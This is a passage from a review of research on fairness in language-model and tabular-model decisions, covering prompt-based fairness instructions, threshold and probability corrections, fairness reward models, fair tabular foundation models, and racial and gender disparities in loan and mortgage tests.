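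*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the clearest attempt to measure arbitrariness and discrimination separately. Language models rewrote consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, and were told to keep the facts the same. Two GPT models and a third system that outputs probabilities then decided whether the company should offer money, some other remedy or nothing. In the main test of 1,000 complaints, writing like an older, better educated or wealthier person raised the chance of a monetary remedy by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

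Some of those differences may arise because the rewrites changed the facts. Two models checked a sample of the rewrites for changes that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other flagged 11.7%. The instability persisted among the rewrites that neither model flagged. All three systems also responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts, such as a documented bank error, than to style, so they were not simply answering at random.

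Bias and instability also need different remedies. Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before GPT-4o-mini decided it. The gaps by education and social class fell by about 90%, but individual decisions became no more stable. In *Instability Floors*, taking the majority decision of five runs removed 39% of the disagreement between runs. A majority vote would not help an applicant whom the model consistently rejects because of her sex, since all five runs would give the same answer.

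## Can a prompt enforce group fairness, or must it be imposed from outside?

Statistical parity and equalized odds are measured over many decisions, but a language model usually processes one person's case at a time. Even if the prompt instructs it to approve men and women equally often, it has no count of the men it has approved when it evaluates a woman's application. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) identifies this as a basic difficulty for fairness instructions, because the goal concerns whole groups while every case gets the same prompt.

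A rule that judges people one by one can still produce equal rates across groups, as some ordinary classifiers with bias reduction do. But someone has to choose that rule by counting decisions across many people, and an instruction alone does not provide those counts. Cherepanova and colleagues narrowed gaps with optimized prompts and selected examples, but they chose the prompts using rates for each sex that they measured outside the model.

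The 2024 study tested plain instructions on a text task, asking Google's PaLM 2 S to decide whether online comments were toxic. Among harmless comments, the model flagged those about Muslims 1.89 times as often as those about Christians. The researchers added sentences asking it to be fair in general, fair to religious groups, or fair to one named religion. These instructions either left the gap wide or made the model worse at recognizing toxic comments. A small correction model that adjusted PaLM's probabilities narrowed the gap with little loss in performance.

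### Showing the model several people at once

PaLM 2 is an old model, and it was given only one comment at a time. In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the second limitation. The newest version puts 12 people in each prompt and tests Mistral Small, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. It compares groups by sex in Adult and by race in COMPAS. It also uses 19,789 self-reported law school applications to compare admission predictions for Black applicants with those for everyone else.

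The prompt states one of six definitions of fairness. Four concern groups: statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal accuracy. The other two concern individuals. One requires the same decision for two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute, and the other forbids the model from using that attribute.

The equalized odds instruction mentions the false positive rate but not the true positive rate. The model also cannot check its error rates, because it does not have the real outcomes. The parity instruction is the only one whose result the model can verify by counting.

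Each batch has three people for every combination of group and outcome. The model judges the batch in five different orders, and each person gets the majority decision. In the few-shot version, the prompt also includes, for each person, the most similar training record from the same group. If one group has a smaller share of positive examples, the method relabels some of that group's negative examples as positive until the shares match.

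A batch passes the group fairness test if the rates of positive decisions differ by no more than 20 points. With six people from each group, that means the numbers of positive decisions may differ by at most one. These are the averages over the three models and the four group definitions, in percent:

| Dataset and prompt | Batches passed, without and with a definition | Accuracy, without and with a definition |
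|---|---|---|
| Adult, no examples | 61 → 66 | 72.7 → 58.8 |
| Adult, with examples | 60 → 68 | 72.9 → 60.4 |
| COMPAS, no examples | 46 → 56 | 65.6 → 57.5 |
| COMPAS, with examples | 49 → 58 | 63.4 → 57.1 |
| Law school, no examples | 46 → 54 | 65.2 → 57.0 |
| Law school, with examples | 49 → 58 | 70.3 → 58.9 |

Stating a definition improved the fairness score in all 72 comparisons and lowered accuracy in all 72. Chhikara and colleagues take the first result as strong evidence that models can act on a stated definition. But tossing a coin for each person would do about as well. If the test uses the absolute gap, the share of batches that coin tosses would pass is

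$$\frac{\binom{12}{5}+\binom{12}{6}+\binom{12}{7}}{2^{12}} = \frac{2508}{4096} \approx 61\%$$

On COMPAS and the law school data, the instructed models were still below this level. Their accuracy had also moved towards the 50% expected from coin tosses, about halfway on COMPAS and more than halfway on the law school data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models relying less on everything in the record, including race.

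On Adult, Mistral passed 79% of the batches when given a group definition, the highest rate of the three models. But a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer passes this test easily, and Mistral's average scores imply that it predicted a high income for roughly one person in nine, although half the people had one. Its accuracy was only 56%.

The loss of accuracy was mathematically avoidable because the base rates in these batches are equal. Perfect predictions would give three positive decisions to each group and satisfy all four group definitions.

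The parity instruction should have been easy to follow, because the model only had to give both groups the same number of positive decisions. Batches passed 57% of the time without examples and 64% with them. The majority vote may partly explain the failures. For example, the model could pick three men and three women in each of five orderings. If it always picks the same three men but spreads its other picks over five women, each picked three times, the vote approves three men and five women, which breaks parity even though every ordering met it. The study reports the scores only after the vote. Asking the models to reconsider their answers raised the average score over all four group definitions from 60% to 64%.

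The study also does not test its main idea, because it does not compare judging people in batches with judging them one at a time. A bank could not build such batches anyway, since balancing them requires knowing in advance who will repay.

The results for individual fairness look much better. The prompt showed a person beside a copy with a different sex or race. Without an instruction to treat the two equally, the models gave them the same decision in 62% of cases on Adult, 71% on COMPAS and 86% on the law school data. With that instruction, all three figures rose to 99% or 100%. But a model that sees both versions together only has to repeat its answer, and in real use it would see only one. The 38% disagreement on Adult is also far above the flip rates in studies that show one version at a time, so the side-by-side layout may have encouraged the models to contrast the two.

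### Closing a gap with different thresholds

The alternative is to keep the model's estimates and change the rule that turns them into decisions. Suppose a model estimates each loan applicant's chance of repaying, and its estimates are right on average for both sexes. The bank first approves everyone above 50%. To close the parity gap, it raises the threshold to 70% for men and lowers it to 30% for women.

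| Estimated chance of repaying | Men | Women | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 | Approve | Approve |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | Approve | Approve women only |
| 40% | 10 | 10 | Refuse | Approve women only |
| 20% | 30 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |

The bank approves 60 men and 40 women with a single threshold, and 50 of each with separate thresholds for men and women. Ten men lose a loan that six of them would have repaid. Ten women gain a loan, but six of them will default, which may leave them worse off than if the bank had refused them. Overall accuracy falls from 76% to 74%. The equal opportunity gap shrinks from 14 points in the men's favour to 6 in the women's.

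The bank could instead leave the men's loans unchanged and approve 20 more women. It would then have to lend to ten women with a 20% chance of repaying, and 14 of the 20 new loans would end in default.

Either way, the bank gives up some individual fairness. With one threshold, changing a person's recorded sex alters nobody's decision, provided the estimates ignore sex. With the 70% and 30% thresholds, it alters the decision for all 40 people in the two middle rows, a flip rate of 20%. A man with a 60% chance of repaying is refused, while a woman with a 40% chance gets a loan.

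This open use of sex also creates a legal difficulty. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, point out that hiring, housing and loan decisions are subject to anti-discrimination principles such as disparate treatment, which concerns treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. They do not discuss thresholds, but a separate threshold for each sex is clearly open to that objection. A more practical obstacle is that most corrections of this type require knowing each applicant's group, which *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* considers infeasible at decision time, especially for language models.

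### Correcting a closed model from its probabilities

Xian and colleagues designed a correction that does not need the applicant's recorded group and works with commercial models whose internals are closed. For Adult, it has five steps:

1. Delete sex and race from the record. Ask the model whether the person's income is above $50,000, with lettered answers.
2. Ask for the person's sex twice, once stating that the income is high and once that it is low.
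3. Read the probability that the model assigned to each letter, and multiply these to get four numbers. If the model gives a 60% chance of a high income, and an 80% chance that a high earner with this record is a man, then "man with a high income" gets 0.48.
4. Adjust the four numbers with a logistic regression trained on people whose sex and income are known, because a model's raw probabilities are often badly off.
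5. Train a small fair classifier on the adjusted numbers.

The method rests on proofs that these probabilities, if they are correct, contain everything needed for the most accurate fair decision. For statistical parity with equal numbers of men and women, the best rule is to predict a high income when

$$P(\text{high} \mid x) > \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,\big[P(\text{man} \mid x) - P(\text{woman} \mid x)\big]$$

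where $x$ is the record and the training process sets $c$ so that the two rates come out equal. If $c$ is 0.1, a record that looks 90% likely to be a man's faces a threshold of 58%, and one that looks 90% likely to be a woman's faces a threshold of 42%. The rule thus replaces two fixed thresholds with a sliding one. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's estimates are unlikely to be as accurate as the proofs require.

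They tested GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 3 on two collections of texts and on the tabular datasets Adult, COMPAS and ACS Income. Race was the sensitive attribute in COMPAS and ACS Income. Before correction, the most accurate classifiers built from the language models had parity gaps of 18 percentage points on Adult, 22 on COMPAS and 31 on ACS Income, where the gap is between the two racial groups furthest apart.

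The researchers then varied how strictly the classifier had to equalize the groups and plotted accuracy against the remaining gap. A crude way to shrink every gap, at some loss of accuracy, is to give a random share of people the most common answer. The corrected classifiers were generally more accurate than this method at the same gap. The comparison also counts only accuracy above that of always giving the most common answer, so a useless model cannot score well.

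Leaving out the questions about sex or race made the trade-off worse in nearly all cases. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the models could barely infer a defendant's race from the record.

The language model is more useful when the institution has little data. On Adult, with fewer than 1,000 labelled people, the four numbers supported better trade-offs than the original table. With more data, classifiers trained directly on the table did better. A bank with years of repayment records would therefore gain little from using a language model.

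This correction automatically passes the usual flip test, since the record no longer contains sex. But the threshold still depends on how male or female the rest of the record looks. A woman whose occupation and working hours are typical of men faces a stricter threshold than other women, even though the correction is meant to help women as a group. The correction also requires the model to guess every applicant's sex or race, which some applicants may find no more acceptable than recording it.

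### Giving fairer reasoning more votes

Hall and colleagues try to filter out biased reasoning instead of adjusting the rates. They had four Llama models write answers to 4,395 questions from BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped guesses. The answers contained 255,000 reasoning steps, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased. They then trained a small Llama model, called the fairness reward model, to predict these labels.

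To decide a new case, a language model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The reward model scores every step from 0 to 1, and the average $r_k$ determines how much chain $k$ counts in the final vote:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

In one COMPAS case, a reasoning chain that treated being Black as a risk factor scored 0.70 and a chain that set race aside scored 0.93. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the second chain gets about 3.2 times the weight of the first. A smaller $\tau$ increases this ratio, while a very large one turns the method into an ordinary majority vote.

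The same reward model reduced the false positive gap between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% while keeping accuracy about the same. With Llama 3.2, it also narrowed gaps in comment moderation and in predicting occupations from biographies, without retraining for either task. Telling the model to be fair sometimes narrowed the gaps too, but it substantially reduced accuracy. With Mistral 7B on COMPAS, the sum of the true and false positive gaps shrank, but the equal opportunity gap was wider than with an ordinary majority vote.

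The labels are the method's weak point. Three of the researchers checked samples of 100 steps and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on about 75% of them, compared with 88% among themselves. Most steps are unbiased, so two labellers would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers scored 0.23 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.61 with each other. GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked a step as biased just because the step mentioned a group.

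The reward model's scores also don't reflect how much a step matters to the answer. In another COMPAS case, one chain cited a racial statistic but based its answer mainly on the defendant's short record, while the other used race in its final assessment. The first scored 0.7443 and the second 0.7450, so the worse chain got slightly more weight.

More fundamentally, the method can only penalize bias that appears in the text. If a model gives too much weight to prior arrests, every reasoning step may look neutral while the group gap stays wide. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the method is likely to miss bias that shows up only in statistics. Suppressing chains that cite race might well lower flip rates, but they did not measure this.

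### Models made for tables

Another option is to replace the language model with a tabular foundation model. This is also a large pretrained network that can learn a new task from examples in its input, but it trains on tables, often artificial ones, instead of text. A bank gives it the records of past customers with their outcomes, adds the new applicants, and gets all the predictions in one pass without further training. A model trained only on artificial tables cannot bring in stereotypes from text, such as those about wives or felons, but it can still pick up group differences in the bank's own records.

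Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built group fairness into the training of such a model, FairTFM. They used 300,000 artificial tables and, in each one, picked a random column to serve as the sensitive attribute. The network had to predict the outcomes of some rows. At the same time, a second part of it tried to work out those rows' groups from the network's internal representation of them. Training rewarded this second part for guessing correctly but pushed the rest of the network to make the guess harder. The main network in effect minimizes

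$$L_{\text{outcome}} - \lambda L_{\text{group}}$$

where each $L$ measures prediction error. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding the group, including clues from proxies.

The researchers tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from US census surveys, one for each combination of five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight states. The table gives averages in percent and percentage points. TabPFN 2.5 is a leading tabular foundation model without fairness training, and XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

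| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| XGBoost | 74.4 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| FairPFN | 69.0 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 7.2 |

With the milder setting, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression and had gaps about 30% smaller. The stricter setting narrowed the gaps further but lowered accuracy by another 4 points. The study does not report the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, so part of that narrowing could come from more uniform decisions. However, given two people with different outcomes, the stricter model still ranked them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the milder one. Another 12 tasks from six other datasets, including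 Adult, showed the same general pattern.

On income data from Alabama, FairTFM was competitive for sex and race with ordinary classifiers that had bias reduction applied. For age, the ordinary classifiers offered better trade-offs on equal opportunity and equalized odds. FairTFM is more convenient, however, because the ordinary classifiers must be retrained for each task and each fairness requirement.

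FairTFM does not receive the sensitive attribute of the person being assessed, so changing that field cannot change the decision, though this does not make the model counterfactually fair in Kusner's sense. FairPFN, an earlier model, was designed to meet that causal standard. Its developers trained it on simulated data with both biased and fair versions of the outcomes, so training did not require an agreed causal model of real borrowers. FairPFN had the smallest parity gap in the table, so pursuing counterfactual fairness also partly achieved group fairness. However, it ranked people less accurately than any other model in the comparison.

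### What each method needs

| Method | Known outcomes | Group membership | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the prompt | Only for solved examples | Everyone in the batch | Ordinary prompting |
| Separate thresholds | Not for parity, but needed to equalize error rates | Every applicant | A probability for each applicant |
| Correction from probabilities | Hundreds or thousands of past cases | Past cases only | Probabilities of the answer letters |
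| Fairness reward model | None for the new task | None | Written reasoning, 32 times per case |
| Fair tabular model | Past cases in the input | Past cases only | The published model |

A lender that has not recorded its customers' race cannot use the correction or the fair tabular model to equalize approval rates by race. It could still run the reward model, but it could not tell whether the model had narrowed the gap.

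## Loans and mortgages

US mortgage lenders record applicants' race so that others can check their decisions later, but the law bars them from using it to decide. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) also makes public the financial details and outcomes of millions of applications, so researchers can test language models on recent, real applications, which is harder to do in criminal justice or medicine. The tests on smaller loan datasets came closer to the benchmarks, and they also show how much the results depend on how a row is converted to text.

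### One applicant in several formats

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten open models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Eight were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and two were FinMA models, which their developers had fine-tuned for finance. The researchers wrote each applicant out in seven formats. Here are four of them for the same woman, leaving out the purpose of her loan:

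| Format | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| JSON (the default) | {age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months} |
| GReaT | age is 32, sex is female, loan duration is 48 months |
| Text | The age is 32. The sex is female. (And so on, with one sentence for each feature.) |
| LIFT | A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months |

The other three are a bulleted list and the code for a table on a web page (HTML) or in a typeset document (LaTeX).

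The performance measure was the weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and gives the more common outcome more weight. With JSON and no solved examples, none of the ten models beat a logistic regression trained on 80% of the data. Seven models beat the better of two trivial rules (approving everyone or refusing everyone) on the US data, but only one did on the Ghanaian data and none did on German Credit.

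Changing the format often changed the score, but no format was best in every case. On the Ghanaian data, the best results came from Gemma 2 9B with GReaT and Llama 3 70B with LIFT. On German Credit, they came from the FinMA models with the list and text formats. More natural sentences did not reliably improve scores. A few combinations slightly outperformed logistic regression, although the paper's conclusion says that none did. With 70 combinations per country and test sets of roughly 120 to 290 people, a few good scores could easily be due to chance.

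With JSON, the gaps between men and women were mostly small. Each cell gives the size of the parity gap and then the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points.

| Model | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 / 8 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| FinMA-full 7B | 13 / 16 | 3 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 17 |
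| Random guessing | 15 / 38 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 35 |

The models often gave every applicant the same answer, so the zeros are not evidence of fairness. A bigger problem is that random guessing, in the last row, had equal opportunity gaps in Germany and the US about twice as wide as any language model's, even though it favours neither sex. Chance would rarely produce a 38-point gap among 200 German test applicants, so there may also be an error in the calculation. Azime and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on financial data can amplify historical gender bias, but FinMA's 16-point gap is too little evidence to support this, especially because the dataset does not reliably record sex.

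In the Ghanaian data, the outcome is whether the bank granted the loan, but the question in the prompt is whether the applicant will repay. The records come from a study of gender discrimination by Ghanaian banks, so a model that predicted the outcome perfectly could be reproducing that discrimination. A trained classifier could also infer the outcome from one of the features, the share of the requested amount that the bank granted.

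Azime and colleagues report that the GReaT and LIFT formats tended to raise F1 scores and widen gender gaps, but the effect varied by model and country. For example, the instruction-tuned Gemma was fairer on the US data in some formats and less fair in others. A lender that tests a model on JSON inputs and then uses it on sentences would need to repeat the fairness test.

Solved examples had a clearer effect on performance, raising average F1 scores by 4.9% to 59.6% relative to prompts without examples. The prompts contained two to eight examples, balanced by sex, and most of the gain came from the first two. Fairness did not consistently improve. On the Ghanaian data, eight examples produced equal opportunity gaps of more than 10 points in some formats, and on the US data fairness tended to get worse, though the gaps narrowed in other settings.

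The researchers also replaced parts of each record with values from other applicants to see which parts affected the answer. In the US data, the loan's identification number had a strong influence. They call these experiments inconclusive overall, but this result is a reason to delete such columns before writing a row out as text.

More elaborate systems can have similar problems. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) splits credit assessment among several language-model agents and tests the system on German Credit. Switching the recorded sex from male to female changed 14 of 115 decisions and lowered accuracy from 65% to 58%. Removing sex from the data lowered it further, to 51%. The researchers attribute this to bias from correlated features, but general instability is at least as likely, and they don't report how much the results vary between identical runs.

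### Stated race, names and cities

The mortgage studies use larger samples and more realistic applications. In the first, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Public HMDA records contain no credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They labelled the applicant in each version once as Black and once as white, which made 6,000 prompts. In two further experiments, they replaced the race label with a name or a city.

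| What signals race | Fewer approvals for Black applicants | Higher interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated in the prompt | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| A typically Black or white name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| The city in the state with the largest or smallest Black share | 0.3 points | 0.06 points |

The approval figure for cities, which comes from a later presentation by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), could easily be due to chance. The other five differences are statistically significant. Stating that an applicant was Black had about the same effect on approvals as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points.

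The same model judged the same loans in all three experiments, so the table shows how much the type of signal matters. In a survey, over 80% of people had associated each name with the intended race, so ambiguous names cannot explain why the approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3. GPT-4 Turbo either did not infer race from most of the names or made little use of that inference. Cities are a much weaker signal, since in twelve states the Black share of the population differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two cities.

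The racial gaps were largest for weak applicants. At a credit score of 654, when race was stated, the gap was 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.47 percentage points in interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate difference would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues repeated the test that stated applicants' race on seven other models from 2023 and 2024. All eight models, including the original, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but only five recommended significantly fewer approvals. Llama 3 8B had no approval gap because it approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered 74% of the prompts about Black applicants and nearly all of those about white applicants. An audit that dropped the unanswered prompts would miss this difference in treatment.

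In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that applicants' risk factors explained most of the racial difference in human lenders' mortgage denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of it. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was several times larger when race was stated, but about the same size when names signaled it.

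#### What remains when the prompt omits race

Removing race, names and cities would end direct discrimination in this test, but not all differences between groups. Bowen and colleagues obtained the real credit scores and later payment records for another 1,000 approved loans. When the prompt didn't mention race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates that were on average 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers. After accounting for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the difference was 0.06 points, which could be due to chance. When the prompt stated the borrower's race, the adjusted difference was 0.43 points.

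A flip test would miss the 0.30-point gap that remained with the race-blind prompt. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether the risk factors justify it.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the penalty for stated race makes no commercial sense, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments equally often. But the estimated difference in delinquency is imprecise, at 1 percentage point with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The stronger evidence is that adding one word to the prompt raised the recommended rates for the same loans.

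### The neighbourhood as a proxy

A real lender would not put an applicant's race in the prompt, but it always knows where the property is. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of neighbourhood using 8,373 real applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, all for homes in census tracts (small statistical areas) that were at least 50% Black, 50% Hispanic or 30% Asian.

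For each application, the researchers found a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and had a similar income level. They then made a second version of the prompt, replacing only two lines with that tract's figures for income relative to the metropolitan area and percentage of minority residents. Income, loan amount, debt and property value stayed the same.

Four small open models decided whether to approve each version and chose reasons for any denial from the nine codes lenders use. Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap, 20.6 percentage points, was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the white-tract versions. A Llama model fine-tuned for finance had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen2.5 7B had them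 in 11.

The extra denials fell mostly on one version, which random instability would not produce. The cause is less certain, because the matched tracts could still differ slightly in income, and a model might react to any large percentage in that line of the prompt. A control with a high percentage of something irrelevant would help to rule out the second possibility.

The neighbourhood is also a less subtle proxy here than it first seems. Bowen and colleagues named a city and left GPT-4 Turbo to make any inferences from it, while this prompt gives the minority share as a number. The test therefore shows what could happen if a lender includes census data in the prompt, but not that a street address would have the same effect.

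#### Equal denials with different reasons

Mistral 7B had almost no gap in decisions. In New York, it denied 20.9% of the applications from Hispanic tracts in each version. But among applications it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the other. It chose "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority-tract versions, compared with 7.7% of the others. These percentages are consistent with 40 and 6 of the same 78 applications.

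Other models had different patterns. Llama 3.1 cited collateral more often for minority tracts, even though the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions. The finance model cited credit history more often, although the prompt contained no credit history. In Georgia, it did so in 52.6% of denials for Black tracts, compared with 45.9% for the white-tract versions.

The reasons matter because US rules require lenders to tell rejected applicants specifically why they were turned down. Someone who learns that their debts are too high can pay them off or dispute the figure, but someone told only "Other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly. On average, the model and the lender shared only 21% to 40% of the reasons that either gave.

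#### Every applicant had already been turned down

The sample consists entirely of applications that a real lender had denied, because only those come with official reasons. The comparison between the two versions is still valid, since each pair describes the same applicant, but the gap may be different for approved applications.

Llama 3.1's 20.6-point gap applies to weak or borderline applications, where Bowen and colleagues also found the largest differences. In 2023, lenders denied 12% of Hispanic white applicants for ordinary home purchase loans. If 12% of applicants resembled this sample and Llama 3.1 treated everyone else equally, the gap across all applicants would be about 2.5 points. The gap could be higher, because nobody tested the other applications.

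Second, the study's data do not show which version got the right decision. Measured against the lenders' decisions, every approval was a mistake, so Llama was more accurate on the minority-tract versions and too lenient on the others. But some of the lenders' denials may have been unfair, and lenders also had credit scores and other information that the models lacked. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this missing information may also have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Without repayment records, researchers cannot calculate an equal opportunity gap.

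### Telling the model to be fair

Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions. One told the model to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. Another told it to use only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood. The third gave it the role of a fair lending examiner and warned that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. The table shows how much higher each model's denial rate was for minority-tract versions, in percentage points, averaged over the 15 combinations.

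| Model | No instruction | Obey the law | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Finance Llama 8B | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood worked best overall, but it barely helped the finance model and slightly widened Qwen's gap. Giving the models the role of examiner made results worse for three of the four.

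The instructions also changed the reasons the models cited. Without an instruction, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 with the instruction to obey the law and 29 with the role of examiner. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models may respond to fairness instructions by becoming less specific, but in their results the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood lowered the number to 15. That instruction also removed Llama 3.1's bias in citing collateral, but the model then cited credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of 15 combinations, which it had not done without the instruction.

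Bowen and colleagues had much better results with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap by stated race and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 points to 0.14. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Several differences could explain the conflicting results. GPT-4 Turbo is far more capable than the four small models, and the label "Black" may be easier to disregard than a figure about the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also put their instructions in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for general rules, and used a chat format on which three of the models had not been trained. They caution that this may have weakened the instructions. Nobody has tested both sets of instructions on the same model and applications.

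Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, object that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. The remaining interest rate gap in GPT-4 Turbo gives this some support, since a lender that checked only approvals would have concluded that the bias was gone. Cook and Kazinnik instead changed the internal calculations of open models, which reduced the differences in loan terms between Black and white applicants by a third on average.

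### Equal approvals, unequal internal signals

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for hidden bias in models whose decisions seemed fair. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. It approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, with 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name. This agrees with Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no significant effect of names on credit decisions in newer models.

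Gemma processes a prompt in 48 layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a representation. Tripathy and Buckmann took each layer's representation just before the model answered, subtracted the white-name version from the Black-name version, and averaged the differences over all pairs. If the names made no systematic difference inside the model, this average $\mu$ would be close to zero. Instead, its length grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

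The difference grows substantially, but the representations also get larger. At both layers where the researchers compared the two, the difference was only about 1% of the representation's size.

A difference inside the model may have no bearing on loans, so they tested whether it could change decisions. They took an application's representation $h$ at one layer, added a multiple of the average difference, and let the model finish:

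$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\mu$$

With $\alpha$ at 40, doing this in the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white-named applicants into denials. Pushing denied applications with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. In a control test, differences between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect.

This is good evidence that the model's internal signal for race can affect its lending decisions, but not that it normally does. An $\alpha$ of 40 is 40 times the average difference between the names, and a push that large might disrupt the model in other ways. The control is also weaker than it seems, because differences within a racial group were smaller, so the same multiple gave a smaller push. Adding an unrelated difference of equal length would be a stricter test.

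The models do not share one consistent bias. Pushing Qwen2.5 14B to change its decisions worked best on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, the push made the output incoherent before it could reliably change decisions.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, partly address the problem of shifting a model's internal representations too far. They removed explicit signs of the protected attribute from the prompts, then shifted the model's representation of that attribute by an amount scaled to the range they had measured on other texts. In four simulated tasks, including credit scoring, they found that predictions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where changing the text suggested little or no bias.

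Gemma treated the two sets of names equally in its decisions, which matter more to an applicant than the numbers inside the model. But this equality holds for one prompt and one version of the model. Tripathy and Buckmann could create a racial gap by rewording the prompt or lightly fine-tuning the model, so a lender that changes either would have to test its decisions again.

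## Patients and students

Hospitals and schools keep detailed tables, but few researchers have given these tables to language models and measured the gaps between groups. The evidence on health consists of GPT-3.5's results on 89 heart patients, a handful of studies of hospital records (most using data from one Boston hospital), and a larger number of tests on written cases. The evidence on education consists mainly of the PISA results, the law school applications that Chhikara and colleagues used, and one large study of invented college applicants.

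### When a changed answer is good medicine

Doctors often have a good reason to consider a person's sex, while lenders have none. Suppose that 30% of men and 20% of women with certain symptoms have a disease, and that a hospital orders a scan when the risk exceeds 25%. A model that predicted these risks exactly would send all of the men for a scan and none of the women. Changing the recorded sex would change every decision, a flip rate of 100%. If the hospital deleted sex from the records, and half the patients were women, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 25%, which is too low for the men and too high for the women.

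In medicine, a flip is a fault only if the change in the estimate doesn't match a real difference in risk. Studies of language models rarely check whether it does.

Race is a more disputed input than sex or age. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* notes growing evidence that including it can create or worsen health inequities. Race may predict an outcome partly because of unequal care in the past, and a model that uses it can perpetuate that inequality.

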